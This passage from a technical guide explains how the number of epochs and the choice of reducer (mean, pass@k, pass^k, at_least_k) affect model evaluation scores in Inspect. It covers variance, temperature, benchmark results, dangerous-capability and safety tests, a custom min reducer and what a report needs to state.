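That advice suits a single epoch, or a reducer such as `at_least_k` that returns only 0 or 1, but it suits `mean` over several epochs less well. UK AISI notes that the Wilson interval is wider than necessary for fractional scores. In Miller's even-spread case with 100 samples and a mean of 0.5, five epochs reduce the standard error from 0.050 to 0.034, but `ci_wilson()` gives the same interval as it would for one epoch, so `ci()` is the better choice there.

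### How many epochs pass@k needs

Estimating pass@k takes more epochs than estimating a mean. When the number of epochs, n, equals k, `pass_at_k` is the same as `max`, and each sample scores only 0 or 1. The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), therefore used 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and reported pass@k only up to k = 100.

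Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the noise. Write q = 1 − p, and let P(r) be the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k epochs have exactly r epochs in common. For one sample, the variance of the pass@k estimate is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

P(r) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)).

Replacing q with p gives the variance for pass^k. The estimate gets noisier as the groups overlap more, and they overlap completely when n = k. The table applies the formula to pass@5 for samples with p = 0.2, where the true value is 0.67. Its figures include only the random variation between attempts.

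| Epochs | Standard error for one sample | Standard error for the mean of 164 such samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

Going from five epochs to ten cuts the error by 38%, compared with 29% for an ordinary mean, so the first few epochs beyond k are especially valuable.

Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the ready-made version of the benchmark for Inspect, runs five epochs by default and reports pass@k for k = 1, 2 and 5. At p = 0.2, the error for one sample rises from 0.18 for pass@1 to 0.29 for pass@2 and 0.47 for pass@5. Over 164 such problems, chance alone could move the pass@5 figure by about 7 points in either direction. The default requires 820 attempts, against 32,800 at the Codex setting, so it suits a quick check. Someone who mainly wants pass@5 should run at least ten epochs, and more if the budget allows.

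### Lowering the temperature

A model's answers barely vary at a temperature of 0, but Miller argues against lowering the temperature to avoid running more epochs. Suppose that in a true-or-false test at the normal temperature, the probability p of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across samples. At 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between samples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 samples, the standard error for one epoch is 0.050 at either temperature. More epochs can reduce it to 0.029 at the normal temperature but can't reduce it at 0.

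Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If p is spread evenly between one third and 1, the mean is 0.67 at the normal temperature and 0.75 at temperature 0. The lower setting makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that setting. Wang's CRUXEval measurements fit this argument, since the total error was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and only its sources changed.

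If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and the provider returns token probabilities, the probability of the correct token is p, the model's chance of answering correctly. Using that probability as the score removes the randomness from sampling without changing the temperature.

### A Bayesian estimate

A sample with p = 0.2 fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Its observed success rate and the usual estimate of that rate's error are then both 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n epochs, it estimates p as (c + 1)/(n + 2). Five failures give an estimate of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The method can also start from an earlier model's results, and it handles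 partial credit and other graded results.

With the equal starting assumption, the method ranks models in the same order as the plain mean if every model has the same number of epochs, so in practice it adds an uncertainty estimate. That estimate applies to the benchmark's fixed set of questions and doesn't cover how the model would do on others.

Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. They counted how many attempts it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into the order found after all 80. On HMMT, the method took about 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k measure. On BrUMO, it took 27 compared with 49. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not always settle within 80 attempts.

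The comparison's design favours the Bayesian method, because the final order was a ranking by mean score. Pass@k measures something else and could rank the models differently even with unlimited attempts. The results still show that the `mean` reducer needs fewer epochs than `pass_at_k` to put models in order of average accuracy.

Separating close scores still takes many attempts under any of these methods. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 0.608 and 0.621. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts per question and 95% of the time after about 200, or 6,000 attempts per model.

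## How the choice of reducer changes the reported capability

Running more epochs makes a score more precise, but it doesn't determine which score to report. Two models can swap ranks when only the reducer changes.

Suppose two models each make five attempts at every sample. Model A always solves half of the samples and never solves the rest. Model B has a 0.3 chance of solving any sample. Over a large dataset, they would get these accuracies:

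| Reducer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| `pass_at_5` | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| `at_least_2` | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| `mode` | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| `pass_k_5` | 0.50 | 0.002 |

Every reducer in the table scores a sample 0 if the model always fails it and 1 if the model always succeeds. Model A has only these two kinds of sample, so its accuracy is 0.50 under every reducer. Model B's samples all have p = 0.3, so its accuracy depends on the reducer. It is 0.3 under `mean`, 0.83 under `pass_at_5`, which requires only one success in five attempts, and 0.002 under `pass_k_5`, which requires all five to succeed.

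Model B already leads at k = 2, with a `pass_at_2` score of 0.51. It narrowly trails under `at_least_2`, but that result depends on the number of epochs. With six epochs, its `at_least_2` score would be 0.58.

If two models have the same mean, pass@k gives a higher score to the one whose successes are spread thinly over many samples, while pass^k gives a higher score to the one whose successes are concentrated on samples it always solves. Real models fall between these two patterns.

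### Gaps measured on real benchmarks

In an early example from 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. Three problems printed in the paper show where such gains come from. Codex's chances of solving them in one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, the first two chances rise to nearly 1 and the third to 0.39, so the average goes from 0.36 to 0.80.

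The higher figure assumes that someone can pick out the working program. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, which they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to pick a working program from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, which recovers only about a sixth of the gain. Choosing by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random.

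Repetition instead lowers the score when every attempt has to succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 115 retail tasks, such as returning or exchanging an order. GPT-4o completed about 61% of them on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

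Those models are now old, but the gap remains in much newer ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for IT access. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and an attempt passed only if it left the company's database in exactly the right state. The table shows results for five of the models.

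| Model | Average over single attempts | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one point apart on single attempts, well within the margin of error. But Kimi-K3 leads by 23 points on tasks solved at least once and trails by 32 on tasks solved every time. GPT-6 Astra resembles model A in that all 20 attempts had the same result on 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for Kimi-K3.

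The last column counts tasks with 20 successes out of 20, as Inspect's `pass_k_20` would. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher pass^20 figures, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they use the shortcut (c/n)^k. They prefer it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weaker models hard to tell apart.

Some of the variation comes from outside the models under test. Another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues also count API errors and other system failures as failed attempts, which lowers pass^k far more than pass@k. An otherwise perfect agent with a 1% chance of a technical failure on each attempt would solve a task 20 times in a row only 82% of the time, while its pass@20 would stay close to 100%.

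On the same benchmark, the choice of reducer can change how effective a training method appears. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The average success rate rose from 52% to 61%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

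*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inconsistency in hacking tasks, based on a joint exercise by government bodies from nine jurisdictions. In a part led by UK AISI, two unnamed models made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark. One model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks and the other on 49%. Each percentage is also the gap between that model's `max` and `at_least_10` scores, because a task with mixed results scores 1 under `max` and 0 under `at_least_10`.

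Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from 2024 to 2026 five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently.

### Matching the reducer to the question

Milletarì and Kundu match the mean, pass@k and pass^k to the questions each is used to answer. The next table adds `at_least_k` and shows when each choice makes sense.

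| Question | Reducer | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one attempt succeed? | `mean` | People use the system once per task |
| Can the model find a solution within k attempts? | `pass_at_k` | Retries are cheap and the user can recognise a success |
| Will the model succeed k times in a row? | `pass_k_k` | A single failure is costly |
| Can the model repeat a success, or was it a fluke? | `at_least_k` | The number of epochs is fixed in advance |

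`mean` is the right default for most products. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engineer normally runs a coding agent once on a task and needs that run to work. A short function with good tests is an exception, because a program can generate fifty versions and keep one that passes.

The choice between `mean` and `pass_k_k` depends on how the model will be used. A company that handles a thousand different refund requests, one attempt each, can estimate its number of failures from the mean alone. `pass_k_k` becomes useful when the same request keeps coming back, or when the company has to decide which tasks to give a model. It could safely give model A the half of the tasks that model A always solves, but it could not trust model B with any task.

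Rabanser and colleagues add that how reliable an agent must be depends on how much autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

`at_least_k` gives less weight to luck. If a model gets the answer by luck one time in twenty, the expected score over five epochs is 0.23 under `pass_at_5` but only 0.02 under `at_least_2`. However, the reducer also gives no credit for a genuine but rare success.

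### Dangerous-capability tests

Choosing a reducer is hardest in tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The main argument for pass@k is that an attacker can retry and may need only one success. Someone searching for a flaw in a program can run each exploit the model suggests and discard those that fail. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest that pass@10 may be a better metric for tasks that need only one success.

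Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, that even very rare outcomes matter to providers and regulators, because providers serve hundreds of millions of people a day. A harmful response with a one in a thousand chance on each attempt has a pass@5 of 0.005, but the probability that it occurs at least once in a thousand attempts is 0.63.

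Developers also try to elicit a model's best performance in these tests, because underestimating it could lead them to release an unsafe model. They set out such tests in policies called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the resources used for elicitation should match those of the relevant threat actors. Retries are among the cheapest of those resources.

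The main objection to pass@k is that it assumes an attacker can always pick out a correct attempt. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but a novice may be unable to tell a correct laboratory protocol from a subtly wrong one. Failed attempts can also cost money, destroy materials or alert the target.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model has a 0.3 chance of getting each one right. An attacker who can check every step and try it up to five times has about a 0.16 chance of completing the attack. Without any way to check, the chance is about six in a million.

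pass@k can also underestimate the danger. The formula treats attempts as independent, while a real attacker learns from failures and changes the prompt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such adaptive attacks from their method. Nor does pass@k limit what a model could do after further training, as Milletarì and Kundu note, so a low figure is weak evidence about a model whose weights an attacker can download and modify.

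A small k doesn't represent use by millions of people, and none of Inspect's built-in reducers can extrapolate beyond the epochs in the run. Kazdan and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for how success probabilities vary between samples. They also make more attempts at the samples that have proved hardest for the model. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per sample more accurately than earlier methods did.

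For a hacking task with an automatic check, pass@k is more informative, provided k reflects how many attempts an attacker could make. `mean` or `at_least_k` is probably closer to the actual risk when the model gives advice whose errors only an expert would notice. The larger the gap between `mean` and pass@k, the more the risk depends on the attacker's ability to recognise a success.

### Lucky guesses and scoring errors

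pass@k rewards guessing. On questions with four options, a model that picks at random in each epoch has an expected `mean` of 0.25 but an expected `pass_at_5` of 0.76. On true-or-false questions, `pass_at_5` would be 0.97. `at_least_2` reduces the problem without solving it, since random guessing among four options still scores 0.37. Requiring four successes out of five brings this down to 0.02.

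A scorer that sometimes accepts wrong answers has a similar effect. If it accepts each wrong answer with an independent probability of 2%, a model that can't solve a problem has an 87% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 100 attempts. Before reporting a high pass@k, an evaluator should read some of the successful attempts, especially on samples with only one success.

Jiang and colleagues describe a cruder error, in which evaluation code counts the unit tests for one attempt as separate attempts. If the only attempt passes four of its ten tests, it has failed, but the pass@5 formula gives 0.98. In their simulated benchmark, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for agents whose correct scores were between 0 and 0.13. They don't establish how common the mistake is in published results. In Inspect, a scorer that runs ten unit tests should still return one score per epoch.

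### When a score of 1 means safe

In the joint exercise's hacking tasks, a pass meant that the model had broken into something. In its tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, a pass meant that the agent had behaved safely, for example by refusing to find a fake passport. Reducers based on the best attempt suit the hacking tasks but hide the failures that matter in the fraud and leak tasks.

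Suppose a model behaves safely in 80% of attempts, and each attempt scores 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. With five epochs, `max` gives an average score of 0.9997, although about two thirds of the samples will contain at least one unsafe attempt. The evaluator needs the worst score for each sample, but UK AISI lists no `min` among the built-in reducers.

With plain pass or fail scores, `at_least_5` over exactly five epochs gives the same result, as long as every attempt has a score. Another solution is to reverse the scorer so that 1 means unsafe, after which `max` reports the share of samples with any unsafe attempt. For graded scores, a short custom reducer will do:

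```python
from math import isnan, nan

@score_reducer(name="min")
def min_score() -> ScoreReducer:
    to_float = value_to_float()
    def reduce(scores: list[Score]) -> Score:
        values = [to_float(s.value) for s in scores]
        scored = [v for v in values if not isnan(v)]
        return Score(value=min(scored, default=nan))
    return reduce
```

The task then uses `Epochs(5, min_score())`. Even with this reducer, mildly unsafe attempts on many samples count as worse than a catastrophe on one. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the disasters an agent causes 1% of the time if it is safe the other 99%.

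### The best temperature depends on k

Higher temperatures make attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single run at either temperature would understate one of the two figures. Evaluators who want the model's best result for each k need separate runs, while those who want to know how a product behaves should use the product's own temperature.

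More varied attempts don't always improve scores. When Seah and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on the Intercode tasks, one model issued about 142% more distinct tool commands, but its average score fell by 39%. The other model was less sensitive, possibly because its settings also excluded unlikely tokens. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature at all, so evaluators can only report that they used the provider's default.

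### What a report needs to state

A figure such as "pass@5 = 0.83" is hard to interpret on its own, and metrics with similar names can measure different things. Jiang and colleagues use "reliability@k" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents on 104 security challenges, "reliable" means that an agent solved a challenge in both of two passes. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

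To make a repeated-run result interpretable, a report should give:

- the number of samples, the number of epochs, the reducer and its k, with the estimator if it differs from Inspect's
- what counts as a success, including any threshold, and whether a high score is good or bad
- how many attempts had no score, and whether technical failures counted as failed attempts
- the model version, temperature, other sampling settings and tools
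- the limit on time, tokens or money for each attempt
- the score that random guessing would get under the same reducer
- the error bar, and whether it covers only these samples or similar tasks too
- the Inspect version

Reporting the basics takes little space. The appendix of *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the pass@k formula and the sampling settings: eight responses per question, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 (which cuts off the least likely tokens) and a random seed of 0.

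When each attempt has its own cost limit, k attempts can spend k times as much as one. *Baselines Before Architecture* caps each run at $0.75 per challenge, so an agent with two passes can spend up to $1.50 on a challenge. A fair comparison with a single, longer attempt would allow that attempt the same total.

Evaluators should also choose the main reducer before they see the results. One run can produce half a dozen accuracies, and picking among them afterwards can make either model A or model B the winner. Publishing the log or reporting `mean` alongside the chosen figure limits this.

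For the business tasks above, a short statement could read: "GPT-6 Astra made 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. It succeeded in 58% of attempts (95% interval for similar tasks: 54% to 62%), solved 71% of tasks at least once and 46% every time. System errors counted as failures."
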